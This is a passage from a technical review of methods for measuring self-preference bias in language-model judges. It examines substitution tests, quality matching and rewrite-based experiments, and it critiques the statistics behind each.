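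The second step takes the questions on which the judge's response lost and looks for other models whose responses also lost to the same reference. Roytburg and colleagues put such a response in the place of the judge's own and ask the judge to vote again, which gives $v_{\text{sub}}$, its vote for the substitute. The new pair contains nothing the judge wrote. The third step is the paired difference

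$$\text{excess} = v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{sub}},$$

averaged over all the substitutes for a question and then over the $N$ questions. A one-sided paired t-test, with

$$t = \frac{\text{mean excess}}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\text{excess})/N}},$$

checks whether the judge votes for its own wrong answers more than for other models' wrong answers.

The researchers applied this test to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies: the mathematics, knowledge and coding questions of Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, the open-ended tasks of Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues, and reading-comprehension questions from a study by Mahbub and Feng. The table shows some of the results. The middle column is the first column minus the excess.

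| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for others' wrong answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, truthfulness | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 |
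| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, knowledge (MMLU) | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The excess remained significant in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task. On mathematics, nearly all of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and the excess remained significant for only two of eleven judges, both large Qwen models. It remained significant in all six combinations on translation and truthfulness. The counts for the other tasks were seven of eleven on knowledge questions, seven of eleven on code, five of eight on AlpacaEval, one of three on reading comprehension and none of four on news summaries. On knowledge questions, the excess grew steadily with the size of the Qwen model, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

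### What the figure of 89.6% measures

Roytburg and colleagues report that judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. For each combination of judge and task, they divide the judge's vote for other models' wrong answers by its vote for its own wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B on knowledge questions, the ratio is 42.7 / 62.0, or 69%. These ratios average 89.6% if we leave out the four combinations for news summaries.

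The figure therefore describes what the control reproduces when the judge's own answer is absent. Roytburg and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the 89.6% figure on the ICML conference website. In the abstract, it is the share of self-preference covered by the significant cases, but in the lay summary, it is the share of reported instances without self-preference. The paper's results support neither description, since about half of the combinations stayed significant.

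The average also includes ratios above 100%, which occur when a judge votes for its own wrong answers less than for others'. Llama-3.2-3B's ratio on knowledge questions is 167%. Capping every ratio at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

A bigger problem is that the ratio depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose one judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for others' 50% of the time, while a second judge's rates are 15% and 5%. The difference is ten percentage points for both judges, but by the ratio, uncertainty accounts for 83% of the first judge's self-preference and only 33% of the second's. The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret.

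Nor is 89.6% a mediated share. If $m = 0$ stands for a losing response, the ratio is

$$\frac{E[Y(0,0)]}{E[Y(1,0)]}.$$

Both averages hold quality at the same level, so neither includes any effect that authorship has through quality. Their difference is the controlled direct effect at $m = 0$. *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) also notes that this effect has no matching indirect effect.

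The two shares can differ widely. In the earlier invented example, which used correctness as the quality measure, the judge gave its own wrong answers an average of 5 and the other model's wrong answers 4.5, so the ratio is 90%. But quality accounted for only 0.6 of the raw gap of 1.4, or 43%.

### Which questions the comparison covers

If the analysis is restricted to questions that both models fail, the estimated effect applies only to those questions. *Bayesian Methods for Multiple Mediators* (2019) calls this a dissociative effect, meaning the effect of a treatment among the units whose mediator it leaves unchanged. Natural direct and indirect effects describe the whole population. An analyst who has both models' answers can see which questions belong to the subgroup, whereas in medicine nobody can tell which patients do. However, the subgroup consists of hard questions, and the judge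 may behave differently on them than on other questions.

There is some evidence that a judge's preference for its own answers depends on whether the answers are correct. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured how readily six models accepted answers to questions about medical images. The models sometimes favoured their own answers over other models', whether the answers were right or wrong, but on average the preference was stronger for wrong ones. For judges like these, an estimate from wrong answers alone would overstate the bias on a typical question.

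The restriction can also hide a bias. Roytburg and colleagues treat undeserved votes as the only source of harmful self-preference, so they test only $U$. Suppose a judge recognises its own correct answers 95% of the time and other models' correct answers 85% of the time. Every vote for its own correct answers is deserved, yet the judge gives itself a ten-point advantage in any ranking. A test on wrong answers would miss this advantage, but running the same substitution on correct answers would reveal it.

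### Whether the matched answers are equally bad

Two answers can both lose to the same reference even though one is nearly right and the other is nonsense. The excess overstates self-preference if the judge's wrong answers are more convincing than the substitutes, and understates it if they are less convincing.

The news summaries probably show the second error. GPT-4 voted 70% of the time for substitutes' summaries that GPT-5.2 had judged inferior. The substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. Their summaries may have been only slightly worse than the reference, or GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may judge quality differently. In either case, the excess of −22.8 points doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

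Roytburg and colleagues checked their matches in several ways:

- They compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of its substitutes. The two correlated at 0.85 and lay close to the line of equality.
- They varied the minimum number of substitutes per question, which barely changed the average excess.
- They excluded substitutes from the judge's own family, which also made little difference.
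- They kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.
- They kept only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

The first check shows that the substitutes are about as able as the judge overall, but it cannot show that two particular wrong answers are equally bad. The last two checks are stricter. The table gives the average excess, in points, on mathematics, knowledge and code for the three judges with the most self-preference under the same-answer check, with standard errors in brackets. These averages come from a separate analysis and do not match the main results exactly.

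| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

The researchers conclude that their findings hold under every way of matching. That seems right for the many judges with little or no excess, although three of the eleven change sign under each alternative. It is less clear for the strongest judges. All three estimates fall when the substitutes are closest in accuracy, as we would expect if strong models write more convincing wrong answers than weaker ones, but the standard errors are too large to settle the matter.

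The same-answer check addresses a different problem. A wrong answer expresses the model's own belief, so a model that thinks the answer is B may vote for any response that argues for B, whoever wrote it. Żatuchin (2026) raises this problem in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, in a reanalysis of an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models favoured background passages they had written themselves. Such a passage restates what the model already thinks. Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which the human and model texts described the same product, paper or film from the same facts. Five models chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than predicted from each text's general appeal and each judge's habits (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

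For the three judges in the table, the excess persists when the substitutes give the same wrong answer, so shared belief does not explain it. The remaining difference must come from the reasoning or wording around the answer. It could still be a difference in quality, since one argument for B can be better than another.

Roytburg and colleagues offer a further argument based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 when a judge is evenly split and 0 when it is certain:

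$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Judges that were uncertain about pairs containing their own wrong answer were about equally uncertain about pairs containing a substitute, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers take this as evidence that uncertainty, not self-preference, drives the votes. But entropy doesn't show which answer a judge favors, since $H(0.6) = H(0.4)$. A judge that votes for its own wrong answers with probability 0.6 and for others' with probability 0.4 has the same entropy in both cases, even though it favors its own by 20 percentage points.

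### Reasoning before the verdict

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues retested this with five judges on three tasks and describe the benefit as inconsistent. On mathematics, the excess was larger for three judges when they reasoned first. Qwen2.5-14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 9.4 to 18.9.

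On knowledge questions, whether reasoning increases self-preference depends on the measure. With reasoning, four of the five judges voted for their own wrong answers more often, which Roytburg and colleagues describe as a rise in self-preference. But all five voted for other models' wrong answers more often too, and this increase was larger, so the excess of votes for their own wrong answers fell for every judge. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. By the researchers' standard, reasoning seems to have reduced self-preference on this task while making the judges easier to mislead. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used very different numbers of questions (58 and 591 for Llama-3.3-70B) and the researchers did not test the change.

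### Near-equal responses to open-ended prompts

Open-ended prompts rarely have a wrong answer to match on, and two responses almost never have exactly the same quality. Imai and colleagues note this problem for continuous mediators, where almost no one may be in the subgroup whose mediator stays unchanged. The usual solution is to accept a small difference in quality.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matched responses by quality, using 20 models that each answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the responses, scored each one from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two responses to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

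Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal responses in both orders. The bias of judge $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own response both times. The baseline $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ uses pairs of responses that come from two other models and are equal in quality to the judge's own response to the same prompt. The researchers label one response in each pair as the target and count how often the judge chose it both times.

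Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs of responses whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, to check that it could judge at all. The last column shows how often it chose the higher-scored response.

| Judge | Chose own both times | Baseline | Bias (points) | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
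| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own responses, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. Thirteen judges were right on at least 80% of the clear pairs. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and three fell in between. Models that wrote better responses were not clearly more or less biased.

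Four judges with a strong bias toward themselves reduced that bias by an average of 31.5% when they compared the responses on each of the five criteria before giving a verdict. Asking for an explanation first sometimes increased the bias slightly. The results by type of task are hard to use because the paper gives Qwen3-235B-Thinking's bias on text generation as 0.86 in one place and 0.336 in another.

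Yang and colleagues write that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for length and style as well as position effects. It removes only position effects. By definition, the baseline includes each pair twice, with each response as the target once. A judge that sticks to its choice when the order changes therefore succeeds in exactly one of the two cases. If $c$ is the share of these pairs with a consistent verdict,

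$$\rho_i^{\text{null}} = \frac{c}{2},$$

whatever the judge's tastes are. Consider a judge that always picks the longer response. If its own responses are always the longest, $\beta$ is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If they are always the shortest, it is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result could mean only that it writes in a style it does not reward as a judge.

Inconsistent judges also cannot show much bias against themselves, because $\beta$ cannot fall below $-c/2$. DeepSeek-R1's −9.7 points is close to its limit of −10.5. Llama-3.2-3B gave consistent verdicts on only about 1.4% of the baseline pairs, so its score near zero is not evidence of fairness.

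### What "equal quality" means when models set the scores

Using other models' scores avoids the flaw in Chae and colleagues' labelled experiment, where matching on the judge's own scores hid any implicit bias. But two responses now count as equal when GPT-5 and Gemini, taken together, had almost no preference between them. A positive $\beta$ shows that the judge disagrees with those two models by preferring its own responses, which counts as bias only if the two models are right that the responses are equally good.

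The scoring models may not be neutral. Awuni and colleagues cite research which found that judges favour models that behave like themselves. Yang and colleagues say that they excluded the families of the two scoring models, but their 20 models include two Gemma models, which Google makes along with Gemini. If Gemini overrates Gemma's responses, the procedure pairs them with better responses by other models, and Gemma's self-preference looks smaller than it is. GLM-4.5-Air may have had stable preferences that the scoring models did not share. It chose the higher-scored response in only 52% of the clear pairs, yet its baseline implies that about 83% of its verdicts on near-equal pairs stayed the same when the responses were reordered.

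The scores are also noisy. The two models' scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance of 0.25, and their rank correlation was 0.658. Matching on noisy scores causes the same error as putting them in a regression. If the judge's model writes better responses on average, one of its responses that gets only an average score is more likely to be underrated. Suppose true quality and rating errors are normally distributed, with the same spread for both authors, and the two responses in a pair vary independently. With reliability $r$ and a true average quality gap $\Delta$, responses with equal scores still differ in true quality by

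$$E[M_{\text{self}} - M_{\text{other}} \mid Q_{\text{self}} = Q_{\text{other}}] = (1-r)\Delta.$$

In the running example without an interaction, $r = 0.6$ and $\Delta = 1$ leave a difference of 0.4, which adds 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 to the judge's score. Matching would therefore give a direct effect of 0.62 instead of 0.40, as regression did.

A stricter tolerance does not help, because the formula already assumes identical scores. When Yang and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0 to 0.75 points, LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell from 0.336 to 0.266, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed between −0.196 and −0.228. The results are not very sensitive to the tolerance, but varying it cannot detect errors in the scores.

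Human judgments can reveal such errors. Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 responses by quality, ten for each prompt. To make the task hard, the researchers favoured responses with similar scores. The experts and the automatic method agreed in 79.8% of pairs on whether the two responses were equal. The disagreements would do little harm if the errors favoured no particular author, but an overall agreement rate cannot show whether they did. The researchers would need to report, for each judge, how often people preferred its response in pairs that the scoring models rated equal.

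## Rewriting responses to change style or quality

Rewriting creates a comparison by editing an existing response, whereas matching relies on finding two responses that happen to be equally good. An editor, usually another language model, changes either the style or the quality of the response and tries to keep the other the same. A successful rewrite would produce a response with the judge's style and the other model's quality, which the crossover design lacks in its second round.

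### Two routes to the missing score

Authorship cues are text features that mark who wrote a response and that the analyst does not count as quality. An editor can produce the response needed for $Y(1, M(0))$ by restyling the other model's response to read like the judge's, or by lowering the quality of the judge's own response. For $Y(0, M(1))$, the editor can restyle the judge's response to read like the other model's, or raise the quality of the other model's response.

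The table shows what perfect rewrites would give in the worked example with an interaction. Before editing, the judge's own responses average $c + 3.95$ and the other model's responses average $c + 3.00$.

| Original text | Edit | Score after edit | Effect identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other model's | Give it the judge's style | $c + 3.40$ | Natural direct effect, 0.40 |
| Judge's own | Lower it to the other model's quality | $c + 3.40$ | Natural indirect effect, 0.55 |
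| Judge's own | Give it the other model's style | $c + 3.50$ | Direct effect at the judge's own quality, 0.45 |
| Other model's | Raise it to the judge's own quality | $c + 3.50$ | Pearl's indirect effect, 0.50 |

An experimenter can estimate each missing score with two different edits and compare the results. If the other model's restyled responses average $c + 3.40$ but the judge's degraded responses average $c + 3.10$, at least one of the edits changed something it should have kept the same.

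Researchers already edit responses to change their style or quality, but for other purposes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to edit both responses in a pair so that superficial style no longer matches quality, with instructions to preserve content and structure as far as possible. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite the answer to be better or worse on one of them. The researchers use the results to train reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. They accept that other attributes may change too, since a clearer answer may also be longer.

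Srivastava and colleagues also place two answers under an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat them as equal, because neither answers it. The same method could test a judge without rewriting any responses. If a judge prefers its own response when both are irrelevant, that preference is a controlled direct effect at a quality near zero. This effect could differ greatly from the one on useful responses. In the worked example, the bonus is 0.10 at quality 0 and 0.40 at quality 6.

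### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used rewrites to make a judge's own answers harder for it to recognise. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words, giving a short reason for each choice. The models then judged pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right.

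Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges became more accurate in these cases and less able to recognize their own answers. Four other judges showed the same pattern.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | After two synonyms | Recognition of its own answers | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
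| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edit reduces self-preference by reducing recognition. The table supports this only loosely. Mistral-Small's accuracy rose the most, although it rarely recognised its own answers before the edit and its recognition fell by only about one point. The comparison is rough because the recognition figures cover all pairs, while the accuracy figures cover only those in which the judge was wrong.

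A second experiment, on code, raises the same doubt. An outside model restyled the judge's faulty programs without changing their output on the tests. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own programs with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5% after the restyling, while its recognition of its own programs barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages seem to come from only about 22 programs, so chance could explain much of the gap between the two changes.

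The synonyms may also have made the judge's answer worse. Mahbub and Feng tested this by showing the edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. These judges changed their preferences much less, which suggests that most of the effect depended on the judge having written the answer. Thirty annotators also compared original and edited answers 2,500 times and showed no detectable preference. That many comparisons would probably have revealed even a true split of 53 to 47, so any loss of quality must have been small.

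Mahbub and Feng also made the same edit to the judge's correct answers, to test whether higher accuracy on its wrong answers reflected better judgement. A judge that simply chose its edited answer less often would do better when that answer was wrong and worse when it was right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.35 points. It fell by 2.80 points for DeepSeek-V3, where the edit made more verdicts wrong than it corrected.

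### Why paraphrasing brought self-preference back

The synonyms left most of the style intact, so Mahbub and Feng also had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer to make both answers read like the judge's work. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall further.

Mahbub and Feng explain the reversal by shared belief. Once style no longer separates the two answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with, which is usually its own. Belief probably does matter, but it cannot explain an increase without a further assumption. Suppose the judge's leaning towards its own wrong answer is

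$$s + b - q,$$

where $s$ is a bonus for its own style, $b$ is a bonus for agreeing with its belief, and $q$ is a penalty for being the worse answer. A perfect paraphrase gives the competitor the same style bonus, so the leaning falls to $b - q$. For the leaning to rise instead, the judge must give belief more weight when style offers no guidance, or its own style must have counted against it before, or the paraphrase must have changed something else.

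The paraphrase may have made the competitor's answer less convincing, which would shrink $q$. The paraphrasing model had chosen a different option, so it may have restated the argument for the correct one poorly. Mahbub and Feng report quality checks for the synonym edit but not for the paraphrase.

The two experiments also edited different answers. In one, an outside model changed two words of the judge's answer. In the other, the judge paraphrased the competitor's whole answer. If any editing slightly lowers an answer's chances, then editing the judge's answer reduces self-preference and editing the competitor's increases it, which would explain the opposite results. Outside judges reacted little to the synonyms, which is evidence against this explanation in that experiment, but there is no comparable evidence for the paraphrase. Editing both answers in the same way would settle the question.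 Chae and colleagues treated their research proposals this way, having one outside model rewrite them all.

A last experiment tried to pit a judge's preference for its own style against its belief about the correct answer. The judge wrote a reason for the competitor's option, and the competitor wrote one for the judge's option. The three larger models had originally rejected the correct option, but they chose it more often when it came with their own reasoning. Mahbub and Feng infer that these models prefer text they recognise as their own even when it contradicts their beliefs. But larger models may also write better arguments, which a fair judge would reward. It is also unclear how much self-preference these questions provoke, since the substitution test of Roytburg and colleagues found an excess in only one of the three judges it covered, Llama 4 Scout.

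### Cancelling side effects with a second rewrite

Rewriting a response has side effects, so *RATE*, the method of Reber and colleagues, compares two texts that both have them. They developed it to measure how reward models respond to an attribute such as length or positive sentiment, but it works for any judge that gives scores. Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if not, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$.

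1. Take a response that has the attribute. Instruct a language model to remove the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Instruct the model to put the attribute back into the rewritten text.
3. Score both rewrites, ignore the original, and subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it.
4. For a response that lacks the attribute, add it, then remove it again, and subtract in the same way.

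The averages for the two groups of responses are

$$\hat{\tau}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\big[R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i,0))\big],$$

$$\hat{\tau}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\big[R(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0))\big],$$

where $R$ is the score, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of responses with and without the attribute. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by group size.

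The proof that this works divides all other features of a response into those the rewriter never changes, $Z$, and those it may change by accident, $\xi$. It then makes two assumptions. The accidental features of a rewrite follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. And those features add to the score separately from everything else:

$$R = f(W, Z) + g(\xi).$$

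If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the accidental features after one and two rewrites, the expected difference for a response that had the attribute is

$$f(1,Z) + E[g(\xi'')] - f(0,Z) - E[g(\xi')] = f(1,Z) - f(0,Z),$$

because the two averages of $g$ are equal. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would leave $g(\xi) - E[g(\xi')]$ in the result, which is the difference between the original's accidental features and the rewriter's.

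Reber and colleagues use film reviews to show the problem. They tested whether starting a review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it should not. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors without being asked. One misspelt review scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with its rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel greatly lowers the score. The double-rewrite method compares the two rewrites instead and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

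Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. A second test used a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length. As the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive, the single-rewrite estimate of length's effect gradually fell, but the double-rewrite estimate did not.

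The typing errors are a favourable test of the method because GPT-4o corrects them in nearly every rewrite, whichever direction it is rewriting in. Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give a correct answer. These assumptions have to be checked separately for each new attribute.

### Double rewrites of authorship

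To apply the method to self-preference, let $W = 1$ mean that a response is in the judge's style and $W = 0$ that it is in the other model's. Suppose the rewriter never changes quality. Then $\hat{\tau}_0$, which starts from the other model's responses, estimates the natural direct effect. $\hat{\tau}_1$, which starts from the judge's own responses, estimates the direct effect at the quality of those responses. In the worked example, these are 0.40 and 0.45. Both estimates remain valid if the bonus depends on quality, because the additivity assumption restricts only the features that the rewriter changes by accident.

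If rewriting changes quality, the assumption fails for such a judge, though the resulting error may be small. Suppose every rewrite lowers quality by half a point. The other model's responses then have a quality of 5.5 instead of 6, and the estimate is 0.10 + 0.05 × 5.5 = 0.375.

A more basic problem is that the rewriter becomes the author of both texts. The experiment then compares two imitations, both lacking any cue the rewriter cannot imitate. In the simpler example, the direct effect of 0.40 consisted of 0.25 for tidy layout and 0.15 for wording familiar to the judge. A rewriter that can copy the layout but not the wording would give an estimate of 0.25. Estimates from rewrites may therefore be too low even when side effects cancel perfectly.

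Side effects may also depend on the direction. If the judge's style is full and orderly, rewriting towards it may add explanations, while rewriting away from it may not. Let $s_1$ be the average score change from side effects when rewriting towards the judge's style, and $s_0$ the change when rewriting away. The double rewrite then gives

$$\hat{\tau} = \delta + (s_1 - s_0),$$

where $\delta$ is the true direct effect. If the extra explanations are worth 0.20 and rewriting away has no side effects, a true effect of 0.40 becomes 0.60.

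The method further assumes that the side effects of a second rewrite replace those of the first instead of adding to them. Suppose each rewrite drops a detail and lowers the score by 0.10 points. For the judge's own responses, the version in the judge's style has been rewritten twice and the other version once, so the estimate falls from 0.40 to 0.30. For the other model's responses, the numbers of rewrites are swapped and the estimate rises to 0.50. With equal numbers of both kinds of response, the average is still 0.40. An experimenter should therefore start from both authors' responses and not assume that a difference between $\hat{\tau}_1$ and $\hat{\tau}_0$ reflects how the judge treats good and bad responses.

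Using the judge as the rewriter, as Mahbub and Feng did for their paraphrases, makes these problems worse. Both rewrites then contain the judge's own wording, so a preference for that wording cancels out. The judge may also write less well when imitating another model than in its usual style, which would make $s_1 - s_0$ positive. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and we can't tell from the result alone which is larger. A rewriter other than the judge is safer if it belongs to neither author's model family. Repeating the experiment with several such rewriters would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of rewriter.

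### Editing to test an explanation

An edit can also test whether a particular feature explains a difference in scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when developers replace a judge with a newer version. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 scored the same machine-learning research proposals, and the gap between their scores varied greatly from one proposal to another. Features of the proposals predicted 46% of that variation. Longer proposals tended to score relatively higher with Gemma 4 than with Gemma 3.

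To find out whether length or rhetoric caused the gaps, Zhang and Yang took the 24 proposals whose gaps were furthest from the average. Another model, phi-4, made two edited versions of each. One kept the technical claims and numbers but was shorter, with a median of 69% of the original length. The other had no hedging or rhetorical emphasis but was almost the same length. Each judge scored every version, including the original, three times, for 432 scores in total.

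The unedited versions served as a control. Choosing the most extreme cases partly selects for chance errors, so the gaps might have shrunk on a second scoring even without an edit. They barely shrank; the new gaps for the unedited texts correlated at 0.93 with the old ones. Compared with this control, shortening changed the size of the gap by +0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.21), and removing hedging changed it by +0.04 (−0.06 to 0.15). Zhang and Yang, who describe the test as exploratory, conclude that neither length nor hedging is responsible for the gap and that effects above about 0.2 standard deviations are unlikely.

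Length therefore predicted which proposals had large gaps, but shortening them did not reduce the gaps. The same could be true in studies that explain self-preference by its correlation with length or formatting. The test is limited because shortening removed less than a third of the text, and because the unedited control cannot detect side effects of editing, which could have offset a real effect of length. Detecting them would require a placebo edit, which rewrites the text without changing its length or hedging.

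Replacing the judge does not change the proposal, so length is not a mediator here. It can be one in a study of authorship, where the same kind of edit would test whether part of authorship's effect on the verdict goes through length.

### Résumés with summaries written by the judge

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* applied the idea to job applications. Xu, Li and Jiang collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. For each one, a model read everything except the opening summary and wrote a new summary of similar length. The same model then compared its summary with the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

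Most judges chose their own summaries far more often than the human ones. The table gives the share of choices for the judge's summary minus the share for the human one, so 97.6 points means GPT-4o chose its own 98.8% of the time. "Adjusted" figures come from a regression that controls for features of the text. In the last two columns, the model revised the human summary instead of writing a new one.

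| Judge | New summary | New summary, adjusted | Revised summary | Revised summary, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 90.9 | 63.7 |

Xu and colleagues interpret the adjusted figures as self-preference with quality held constant, but neither kind of rewrite is designed to hold quality constant. A new summary may mention different achievements from the human one, even though both describe the same candidate. The revised summaries were produced under an instruction to improve clarity and wording, so a fair judge should often prefer them.

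The regression does not solve this problem. Its controls include word counts, emotional tone, pronouns, parts of speech and overlap with the rest of the résumé. Many of these are closer to style than to quality, so adjusting for them removes part of the direct effect, while differences in clarity may remain uncontrolled. The 81.9 points are therefore neither the total effect of authorship nor its direct effect.

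Better evidence comes from 18 human annotators, who each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. All three judges in the table consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human one. Annotator errors explain some of these cases, but probably not preferences this strong. This preference for their own summaries over human ones could be a liking for model-written prose in general.

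Comparisons between models suggest that this general liking explains much of the apparent self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 27.7 points, but GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, by 39.1 points. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts alone would suggest self-preference, but the crossed comparison shows none. With human ratings as the measure of quality, no judge significantly preferred its own summaries to another model's, but the estimates are very imprecise. The estimate for Llama-3.3-70B against GPT-4o was 12.9 points, with an interval from −21.9 to 47.3.

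The practical consequences do not depend on the mechanism. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. In each simulation, five candidates with human-written summaries and five with summaries written by the judge competed for four places. Candidates with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

### Checking what a rewrite changed

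Rewrites often change more than was requested. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for hidden influences on models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, and measured how often its rewrites had this problem. A language model proposed concepts that might matter, such as an applicant's gender or the length of a résumé, and then produced versions of each application that varied the concept. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated up to 100 pairs of versions per concept on a scale from 1 (not a valid comparison) to 5 (only the concept changes). A concept passed if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5.

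Of the 556 concepts, 235 (42%) failed. The failure rate was 65% for résumés, 20% for loan applications and 27% for admissions. Edits that added or removed one short statement did well. For example, all the sampled pairs passed for stating pronouns and willingness to relocate. Replacing an applicant's university with a more or less prestigious one passed in only 55% of pairs, because the rewriter often changed the type of degree too.

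Rewriting résumés to change their length failed in all three versions the researchers tried, with 10%, 28% and 48% of pairs acceptable. The rewriter could not change the length without changing the content. In a sample of the edits, "longer" résumés were only 4.9% longer than the originals and gained responsibilities and achievements, while "shorter" ones were 34.9% shorter and lost them. A double rewrite does not cancel this kind of dependence on direction. An author's style is more like length than like a pronoun, because it involves the whole text and affects how much the text explains.

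The check is imperfect. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand and came within one point of GPT-5.2 on 80% of them. Two raters choosing at random from the five ratings would come that close 52% of the time. A one-point difference can also change whether a pair passes, since a 4 passes and a 3 does not.

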